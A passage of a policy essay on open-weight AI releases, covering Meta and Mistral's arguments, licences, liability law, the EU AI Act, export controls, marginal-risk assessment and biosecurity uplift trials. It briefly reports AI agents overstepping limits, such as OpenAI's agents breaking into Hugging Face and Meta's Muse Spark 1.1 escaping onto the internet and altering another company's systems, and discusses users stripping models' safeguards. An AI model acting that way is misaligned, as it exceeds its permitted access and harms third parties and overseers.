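Other explanations are more commercial. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen behind those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to stand out from rivals that keep their weights private. Openness also gave Meta a political argument, because Chinese laboratories were publishing models nearly as good as the best American ones. The licence for Muse Spark Open is consistent with a commercial motive, since large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Meta.

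A company worried about misuse would publish its second-best model and keep the best one, because the best model can do the most damage. A company worried about revenue would do the same, because customers will pay most for the best model. Meta's decisions in 2026 therefore do not show how much each concern mattered to the company.

Some critics think Zuckerberg's argument about power wrongly assumes that people could control highly capable AI. If nobody can, giving it to everybody does not distribute power among people. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something far more capable (Fortune, 2026).

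### Did neutrality change any of the decisions?

The table sorts the statements by Meta and Mistral according to the claims each one makes.

| Date | Statement in brief | Kind of claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | LeCun: people can no longer casually misuse Galactica | Users' responsibility | Meta withdrew the demo but left the weights available |
| February 2023 | Meta: researchers need access, within limits that prevent misuse | Needs no neutrality | Meta gave LLaMA to approved applicants |
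| July 2023 | Meta: outsiders will find and fix problems | Needs no neutrality | Meta published Llama 2 |
| October 2023 | Mensch: a model is like a programming language, and application makers are responsible for safety | Moral neutrality; responsibility of application makers | Mistral had just published Mistral 7B without moderation |
| July 2024 | Zuckerberg: openness is good for developers, for Meta and for security | Needs no neutrality | Meta published Llama 3.1 |
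| July 2025 | Zuckerberg: Meta must be careful about what it opens | Conflicts with restricting uses only | Meta kept the first Muse Spark hosted |
| August 2026 | Zuckerberg: wide access keeps power in balance | Mostly needs no neutrality; partly favours restricting materials over knowledge | Meta published Muse Glimmer, then Muse Spark Open |

Mensch's statement is the only one in the table that rests mainly on neutrality. Neutrality also seems to be rarely the main argument in the wider debate, judging by Lambert's lecture. He lists four reasons why people want open models: commercial advantage, scientific progress, preventing a concentration of power, and freedom. Freedom is the closest to neutrality, but it concerns the controllers and why anyone should get to control such a powerful technology. Lambert calls the list unorganised, and as an advocate he may have left out arguments he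 finds weak.

The neutrality argument could still matter even if it was no company's motive for publishing. A company that already wants to publish has to answer the objection that people will misuse the model, and comparing the model to a tool lets it do so in a sentence. The argument would then affect how a company publishes more than whether it does, for example by leading it to skip tests or leave out warnings. Mistral 7B fits this description, but Llama 2 and Muse Spark Open do not, because Meta added safeguards to both. One case out of three is weak evidence, and such comparisons may have done more to reassure employees and investors, whose conversations are private.

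### Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei

The current dispute began in July 2026, when reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging the government not to crack down. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, listed Microsoft, Meta and Mistral among the signatories and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI, which had published open-weight models in 2025, had signed by 28 July.

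Huang wanted the United States to support open models as well as the largest closed ones. Nvidia has a financial interest in this. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that if a few laboratories come to dominate AI, they will be able to design their own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells access to hosted models. Björkegren cites two papers that found open-weight models available for 70–90% less than closed models of equal ability.

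Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that his company had never advocated a ban. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. That danger would be the same whether or not the government published its weights. ANI's *Anthropic Rejects Open-Weight AI Ban, Focuses on Safety* (2026) lists the three measures he proposed instead of a ban: tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for powerful models, open or closed.

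The two men disagreed about how wide access affects security. *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* (Revell, 2026) reported that Amodei disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He did not object to most open models, and neither man was arguing about whether models are neutral.

An incident that same month supports the case for publishing weights. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts many published models. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that staff investigating the break-in triggered closed models' security filters with their questions, so they used an open model instead. Defenders who use a hosted model depend on its provider to recognise legitimate questions during an emergency. Providers could reduce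 this problem by approving defenders in advance, but they would have to know who will be attacked, and small organisations are the least likely to be approved.

Amodei's best argument is that a developer cannot take back a mistaken release or stop users from removing its safeguards. Researchers are trying to build models that resist such tampering, but *Media Monitor* reports that a recent paper found that no current technique withstands every attempt. Testing before publication is therefore a developer's last chance to act on what it learns. Unlike a ban, Amodei's proposal would also leave harmless open models alone.

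The proposal is neutral in the lawyers' sense, since it applies to both open and closed models, but it would affect them differently. A company that hosts its model could pass a test by showing that its filters stop dangerous requests, while a company that publishes weights would have to show that the model itself lacked the dangerous ability, because users can remove the filters. This unequal treatment reflects a real difference in risk. It would also suit Anthropic's business, and supporters of open models have reason to care who designs the tests. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. A badly designed test could add to that concentration.

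Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Financial Times thought his departure could weaken open models and strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia still has the same financial interest, but Lambert describes open models as one of Huang's personal bets and expects much of the funding to disappear. If he is right, American companies may publish fewer models even though no one has changed their mind about whether a model is a neutral tool.

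## Can rules for users replace limits on models?

Dario Amodei's plan to test powerful models before release puts a condition on the models themselves. People who hold the policy claim of the use-not-tool argument would reject such a condition. They would let developers release a model and instead restrict what users do with it, through licence terms or the law.

Rules for users work well when offenders can be identified, the penalty deters most people, and the harm done by the rest can be repaired. Parking rules meet all three conditions because cars have number plates, drivers dislike fines, and tow trucks can clear the road.

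Finding people and deterring them are connected, because people discount a penalty they will probably escape. Morrow's model of temptation gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the invented example of the forged references, a cheap new tool left each of 95 new forgers with a net gain of 39 units. A penalty cancels that gain if

chance of capture × penalty > 39.

If the police catch half of all forgers, a penalty of 80 units is enough to deter them. If they catch one in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 3,900 units, which is 65 times the 60 units a forged reference is worth. A court could hardly justify a penalty that large for one false reference.

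### Licences that forbid uses

A use-based licence lets anyone have a model but forbids listed uses, such as harassing people or spreading false information to harm them. Researchers proposed the best-known family, the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), in 2018. Anyone who passes on a model under one of these licences, altered or not, must pass on the prohibitions too. According to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), the "OpenRAIL" versions allow every use not on the list, while some other versions allow only research.

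The four developers interviewed wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. A team without lawyers usually had to choose between a standard open-source licence, which permits any use, and no release at all.

Stable Diffusion and Llama 2 both came with licences of this kind. Meta's policy for Llama bars users from breaking the law, deceiving people and developing weapons, among other things. Users may not "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" of anyone. Llama 2's licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, which protects Meta from large rivals but does not help victims of harassment.

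RAIL licences spread quickly at first. On Hugging Face, they covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022 and 24%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that the figure was 12.1% by May 2025, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. If this is again a percentage of licensed models, of which there were almost 650,000, the number of models with use restrictions had still grown to nearly 80,000. More than a million other models had no licence.

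Developers have rarely enforced these terms. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that developers had suspended some accounts but that none had sued for damages or an injunction. Stable Diffusion offered a good test case, since many people had used it to make sexual images that its terms forbade. In July 2026, xAI sued a Grok user over misuse, but Grok is a hosted model, so xAI had the user's account to start from.

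The developer of a downloaded model usually doesn't know when someone has broken its terms. Software can detect a particular model in a program, but McDuff and colleagues point out that this does not reveal what people do with the program. They hope that hidden marks in a model's output will eventually make misuse easier to trace.

A developer that did find the culprit might still lose in court. A licence permits the use of something the licensor owns, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers own a copyright in model weights, because the weights may be purely functional. Without copyright, the developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who gets the weights from a friend may not have agreed to it. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows.

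Henderson and Lemley do not much regret this, because companies also use their terms to stop competitors from training on a model's output, and broad prohibitions can scare off researchers who test models in good faith. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses are wrong. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney relied on public law to sue the operators of websites that had adapted open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Those operators ran businesses on the open internet, so they were much easier to find than someone with a model on a laptop.

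Several leading developers now release models without restricting how they are used. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, attached use restrictions to its V2 and V3 models but published R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people do anything with a work if they keep the copyright notice. Microsoft uses the same licence for its Phi models, and Mistral and Alibaba have published many models under a similar one.

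Companies seldom explain at length why they drop prohibitions on use from their licences, but there are good practical reasons. Corporate lawyers already know the MIT licence, and a company that combines several restricted models in one product has to follow the strictest terms of each. Many programmers also refuse to call a model open source if its licence forbids any use. EU law exempts some open-source models from paperwork. A commercial condition like Llama's disqualifies a model from that exemption, though narrow safety restrictions don't necessarily. A developer that never meant to sue anyone also loses little by dropping the prohibitions.

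Use-based licences have some value. A bank's lawyers will read a licence and keep the bank within it, and a website that removes an abusive model can cite the licence's terms. But licences mostly affect people who were unlikely to do serious harm. On their own, they seem too weak to replace a limit on the model, because they rarely help identify a user who breaks them and almost never lead to a penalty.

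### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

Victims can try to sue developers who don't take users to court themselves. The nearest precedent for not holding the supplier of a dual-use product liable for what customers do with it comes from American copyright law. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder. People could use a Betamax to record a programme and watch it later, which the Supreme Court considered lawful, or to make and sell illegal copies. The Court decided that Sony was not liable for selling the machine, because it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

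This test is easy for suppliers to pass because it depends on what a product can do, not on what most buyers do with it. Almost any general-purpose model would pass, however harmful its other uses.

The Court added an exception in *Grokster* (2005). Two companies distributed file-sharing software that had lawful uses, but they promoted it as a way to get copyrighted music and films for free. The Court held that a jury could find them liable for encouraging infringement. A developer that advertises its image generator for undressing celebrities would resemble Grokster more than Sony, even if the generator also had lawful uses.

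The US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) made the rule even more favourable to suppliers. Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had received 163,148 notices in roughly two years about customers sharing music illegally. It cut off 32 customers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court unanimously overturned the verdict. Seven of the nine justices held that a supplier is liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, so knowing about the infringement and doing little to stop it is not enough.

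Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought this rule too narrow. Under it, a provider could safely sell a connection to a man who tells it that his last provider cut him off for piracy. She would have allowed other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting, though the Court has interpreted that narrowly too. In 2023 it ruled that social networks had not aided a terrorist attack by hosting posts from ISIS. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim against American gun manufacturers, who knew that some dealers sold guns illegally to buyers for the drug cartels. In both cases the plaintiffs had not shown that the supplier meant to help the crime succeed. Sotomayor noted that knowing for certain that a crime will follow can count as intent, for example when someone gives a gun to a person he knows will shoot somebody with it.

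In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to win cases against AI companies whose users infringe copyright. Cotropia and Gibson, in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, fault the majority for misreading earlier cases and stretching the meaning of "intent", but consider the decision good on balance because it cleared up a confused area of law.

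These rulings support the claim about responsibility more than the policy claim. They set out when a supplier is liable for someone else's wrong, but Congress can still change that rule or regulate the product. They also may not protect a company whose hosted image generator produces an illegal copy, because the company's own system makes the copy, which a video recorder's manufacturer never does. California's suit against OpenAI is based on careless design, which is a separate issue.

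Leaving suppliers alone is also unusually easy in copyright, because pirating a song harms its owner financially, and money can repair that harm. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes.

### The European dispute over foundation models

The European Commission's original proposal for an AI Act dealt mainly with uses, such as choosing whom to hire. In November 2023, negotiators were discussing whether to add duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products depend. Italy, France and Germany objected in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which located the risks in "the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

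This is the policy claim almost word for word, though the motive was partly economic. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) that Europe needed to regulate applications if it wanted to "play in the top AI league worldwide". In Amnesty International's *EU* (2023), the organization's head, Agnès Callamard, urged the German, French and Italian governments not to give in to the technology industry's claims that the law would hold back innovation.

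The three governments only partly followed their own principle. They wanted every developer of a foundation model to publish a model card, a document that describes the model's abilities, its limits and the results of attempts to misuse it. Developers would also follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, though repeated breaches could later lead to sanctions. These duties concern the model and apply before any user has done anything wrong. The governments were therefore arguing about how strict such duties should be, and they particularly opposed a "two-tier approach" with heavier duties for some models.

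The Act the EU adopted in 2024 has two tiers, and the lower one includes an exemption for open-source models. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 53* and on *Article 55*.

| Model | Developer's main duties |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
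| Open-source model without systemic risk | Have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| Model with systemic risk, open or closed | All the duties of a general-purpose model, and also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

A model has "systemic risk" if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the developer can argue otherwise. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and enforcement with fines starts in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

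Exempting open models from the paperwork is reasonable, because publishing a model gives outsiders much of the same information. But publishing a dangerous model does not make it safer, so the duty to reduce serious risks applies to open models too.

Under the Act, someone who alters a published model takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so most people who strip out safeguards are subject only to laws on what they do afterwards. The original developer therefore has to take these people into account before publishing.

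### California's bill and NTIA's advice

Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors in the campaign against SB 1047, a similar proposal in California. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

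Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it would not punish developers for every misuse. A developer that tested its model and took reasonable precautions would have met its obligations, and the largest companies had already promised to run such tests. Under the bill, the motor manufacturer in Ng's comparison would not have been liable for a blender accident, and could have been liable for a bomb only if the manufacturer had been careless and the bomb was very large.

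Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether people used them in risky settings or for important decisions. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. His first objection supports rules for how models are used, but such rules would not address the second, which supports testing more models. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

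NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, had considered the same choice for open-weight models in July 2024. Its *Policy Approaches* compares three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks, and leaving openness alone or promoting it. The agency recommended monitoring, which meant the government would collect evidence, build the expertise to judge it, and restrict some models only if the evidence justified it.

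NTIA worried that restrictions would slow safety research and drive researchers abroad, while other countries could go on publishing weights. It also noted that people were already making sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models that a restriction on large models would not cover. These models were far below 10 billion parameters, the minimum in its definition of a risky general-purpose model.

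These were good reasons in 2024, when there was little evidence that open-weight models had caused a catastrophe or soon would. But if monitoring begins after a model is published, the government can apply what it learns only to the next model. To avoid this, it would have to test models before publication, which is a step towards limiting release.

### Early access and export controls in 2026

The US government took that step in June 2026, at least for hosted models. An executive order called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse to cooperate have to fear export controls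 or some other intervention.

The fear had a recent basis. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that "export" included access by any foreigner, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. They became available again on 1 July.

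The withdrawal shows that a government can limit a hosted model quickly but bluntly, since American customers lost access because of a rule about foreigners. If Anthropic had published the weights, an order to withdraw them would not have affected existing copies. American export rules have also traditionally exempted most software that a company has already published, so a company could in principle release a model to everyone even if it could not sell that model to a particular foreign customer. Khawam thinks that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning steps that many users depend on and a few companies control.

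The government's early-access review apparently does not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to that summer's campaign for open models, led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. He agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to exempt them from safety checks. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy thinks Meta's plan to publish a later version's weights was no reason to test that version less.

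Checking an open model before publication is useful even though users can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Testers can remove the safeguards first and learn what the model can do without them, which is what the government needs to know. MacCarthy instead answers the objection that such checks are pointless by saying that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by training the model further or distilling it into a new one. This reply is weaker, since a company that hosts a model can watch for such attempts and block them.

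A harder objection is that a ban on a model that fails its test would be impossible to enforce. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun bans disarm only law-abiding people. Many countries have banned guns despite that argument. Most users get a model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. Users could still find the model on the dark web, but most businesses would not look for it there.

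MacCarthy is right about businesses and casual users. The comparison with guns works less well for determined criminals, because someone has to make and smuggle each new gun, while a model can be copied a million times at almost no cost. He admits that American law cannot easily reach foreign sites and developers, and hopes for cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. American courts could also be an obstacle, since some people told NTIA that the constitution protects publishing weights as speech.

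So a government can still make a published model harder to obtain, as Khawam and MacCarthy suggest. This helps when thousands of casual users do most of the harm, but it helps little when one user can do all of it.

### Fraud, harassment and biological weapons

Whether rules for users are enough depends on the harm, and the same model can contribute to several kinds. Fraud is the most favourable case for the policy claim. Fraudsters are often abroad and hard to identify, so penalties are a limited deterrent, but they have to receive money, which gives banks a chance to notice and stop the payment. Stolen money is also easy to repay. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000. Reimbursement repairs much of the harm and gives banks a reason to prevent fraud, even though it does not catch the fraudster.

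A limit on the model would do little to prevent fraud and would greatly hinder honest users, because the text used in fraud looks innocent, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out about phishing emails. Hosted services can still close the accounts of obvious fraudsters.

Harassment is a more mixed case. The person who makes a fake sexual picture may be a classmate or former partner of the victim. The police can identify such people, and they have reputations to lose, so a credible threat of punishment should deter many of them. It will do less against anonymous strangers who use a private copy of a model. The harm is much harder to repair than that of a theft. A court can award damages and order websites to delete the picture, but it cannot find every copy or make people forget what they saw.

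For this reason, rules for harassers need support from limits on models or their distribution. These limits can be narrow, like xAI's eventual block on sexualised images of real people, or a website's refusal to distribute a model trained to depict a particular woman. Neither requires a ban on general image generators, though the original developer of an open-weight generator has to rely on others to apply them.

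A biological attack fails the test almost completely. Investigators may identify the attacker afterwards, but the threat of prison will do little to deter someone who is willing to die or wants to kill as many people as possible. If the attack succeeds, no court can repair the harm, so even a system that punished every attacker would fail to protect the victims.

This doesn't prove that governments should restrict weights. They can act early in other ways, such as by punishing preparations for an attack or requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check what customers are ordering. Such rules don't restrict the model, and Zuckerberg's hope of controlling physical materials rests on the same idea. But the rules have to stop every serious attempt, including attempts by people whom a model has advised on how to avoid the checks. Anyone who relies on these rules to defend the policy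 claim needs evidence that they are strong enough for the particular model, and the claim that models are tools doesn't provide that evidence.

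## How much harm does a release add?

The marginal risk of a release is how much harm it adds. We can't determine that from the fact that people could misuse anything; we need evidence about the particular model, its users and their other options.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a procedure for assessing how much deliberate misuse an open-weight model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search.

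### The six steps

Their own analysis of fake sexual images of real people illustrates the procedure:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as celebrities.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 using older software.
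3. Describe the existing defences. Social networks can remove the pictures, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several of them.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. People can train these models to depict a particular woman, and once somebody shares the result, beginners can use it. Several real cases had already done clear harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can keep them out of circulation, but websites can refuse to distribute versions tailored for abuse.
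6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, better safeguards on future models will not affect the models people already have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added considerably to this risk. They thought the models added little to the risk of attackers finding flaws in software, because they assumed defenders would keep their better access to the best tools.

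They also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six left at least one step incomplete. The exception was a study of sexual images of children. It measured how common computer-generated images were on the forums where offenders trade such material (under 1% were realistic fakes), traced most of the fakes to Stable Diffusion, and examined the weaknesses of several defences.

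Four of the other studies, on phishing, malware, disinformation and pathogens, offered no evidence for the fourth step. The disinformation study showed that a model makes propaganda cheaper to write, but did not include the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators to spread it, which is probably larger. The pathogen study did not compare the model's information with what is on the internet.

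Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study is not necessarily a flawed one. The gaps also don't show that the risk was low. A developer who cites them to defend a release shows only that nobody had measured the harm. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework cannot be used to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of.

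### A worked example

One can write the comparison as a formula:

added harm = (attempts × chance of success × damage, with the release) − (attempts × chance of success × damage, without it) − harm that defenders prevent by using the model

"Damage" is the average damage from one successful attempt, and the chance of success is the chance before defenders use the model. A negative answer means the release reduces harm overall. The formula leaves out every benefit except defence, so a release that adds a little harm may still be worthwhile.

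Suppose a model is good at both forging invoices and spotting forged ones. The numbers in the table are invented and cover one year.

| | No release | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Average damage | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm before defenders use the model | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |
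| Harm that defenders prevent with it | none | $0.7 million | $2.4 million |
| Added harm, compared with no release | none | −$0.2 million | −$0.4 million |

In this example, open weights lead to the most fraud because nobody can close a forger's account. They also help defenders most, because banks can run the model on confidential payment records that they would not send to another company. Publishing the weights is the best of the three choices.

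If forgers with the open-weight model succeed 4% of the time instead of 3%, and the other numbers stay the same, the harm before defence rises to $4.0 million and the added harm becomes +$0.6 million. Publishing is then the worst choice, and hosted access is the best. A developer could hardly measure a difference of one percentage point before the release.

The numbers for open weights should also be based on the model as people will actually use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends testing what a well-resourced team could get the model to do after further training. Such a team can remove the safeguards and share its version with people who could not have done the work themselves, so one skilled group can raise both the number of attempts to cause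 harm and their chance of success.

### The creeping baseline

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the additional risk. Tse and colleagues draw a warning from the same report that if each release is compared only with what came before, small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if every release looks acceptable.

Small increases in risk compound. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by a tenth, the total risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level, though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. OpenAI's comparison of the full GPT-2 with the previous version had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it left out any risk that earlier versions had added.

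Measuring every release from a fixed date, such as the end of 2023, would show the cumulative harm, but it would also attribute to the latest developer harm that earlier releases had already made possible and that would continue without the new one. The added harm and the total are useful for different decisions. A company deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what that model will change, while a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or fraud prevention needs to know the total. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and adjust their release criteria, which would help, although no single company controls the trend.

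The baseline can move quickly. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. According to Semafor, the gap in hacking was four to seven months by August 2026. A release that would add a lot of risk today may add little next year, because someone else may have published a similar model by then.

### When a developer's duty depends on its rivals

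The start-up Reflection AI used marginal risk to justify publishing Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rated the model's effect on biological, chemical and cyber threats, and on loss of control, as "Limited", meaning that Beam did not materially expand these threats compared with similar open-weight models.

One of its tests covered practical knowledge of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open-weight models, with the runner-up at 60.7%. Even the lowest score, 48.3%, was above the reference score of 31%, which is itself above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. Beam therefore added almost no knowledge compared with its rivals, though it might have added a lot compared with a world that had none of these models. It came eleventh on two more practical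 tasks at a computer.

Critics can object that this makes a developer's duty depend on other people's conduct. If Beam had been the first such model instead of the thirteenth, the same weights could have failed the comparison. Cautious developers would have to hold back while careless ones published, and each careless release would make the next one easier to justify.

The best reply is that an action's consequences depend on what others have done. Locking up one quarry's explosives protects hardly anyone if the quarry next door has left the same explosives beside the same footpath. Withholding a model equivalent to a dozen others would deprive honest users of something useful and leave criminals about as well equipped as before.

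This reply is convincing only if the models are equivalent in every way that matters to a criminal, and test scores don't establish that. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. That saving benefits honest users, but it would also benefit anyone running a modified copy for a bad purpose, and Morrow's example of the forgers shows how much a lower cost can matter. The reply also doesn't address the total risk, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe wanted laboratories to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow.

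### Do models help novices with biology?

Biosecurity researchers have tried to measure one part of the formula directly, by giving people the same task with and without a model. The early results were reassuring. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, too small to be statistically significant. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams with a model produced attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of teams without one.

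Newer models helped novices a lot with biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. The study had 57 novices, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the studies published so far. Models made no clear difference on the part that required long written answers about virology.

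Knowing the right answer is different from getting an experiment to work. Two earlier studies in real laboratories had only eight and ten participants, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

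In the summer of 2025, the participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with a model reducing novices' chances of success by about a quarter or more than doubling them.

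That range is wide enough to reverse the answer in the invoice example, where open weights raised the forgers' chance of success 1.5 times in the first version and doubled it in the second. Both figures lie well inside the interval. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its result is stronger evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 than it is for no effect.

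The models helped less than their test scores had suggested. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. Yet both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey badly.

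Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the explanation. They reread the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one task, which began with a planning step at the computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as getting past the planning, but only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory. The models' wrong advice was often the reason the others had not. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

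Nobody can know whether the people with bad plans would have failed anyway. But better models give less wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on inexperience as a security strategy. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect.

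Even a large improvement in laboratory skill would raise the danger of an attack by a smaller amount, because an attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which participants in the trial didn't have to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That increase would still matter a great deal, because a single successful attack could cause a pandemic.

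### What the trials imply for open weights

The laboratory trial tested only hosted models. It measured how much a novice gains from having a model at all, not how much the public release of weights adds. The result is still relevant because the models ran with their classifiers switched off, which is roughly the condition a user can get an open-weight model into. It gives a rough idea of what would have happened if one of those companies had published its best model in mid-2025. Open-weight models have had more than a year to catch up, so the estimate may already be too low for the best of them. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice and ask better questions.

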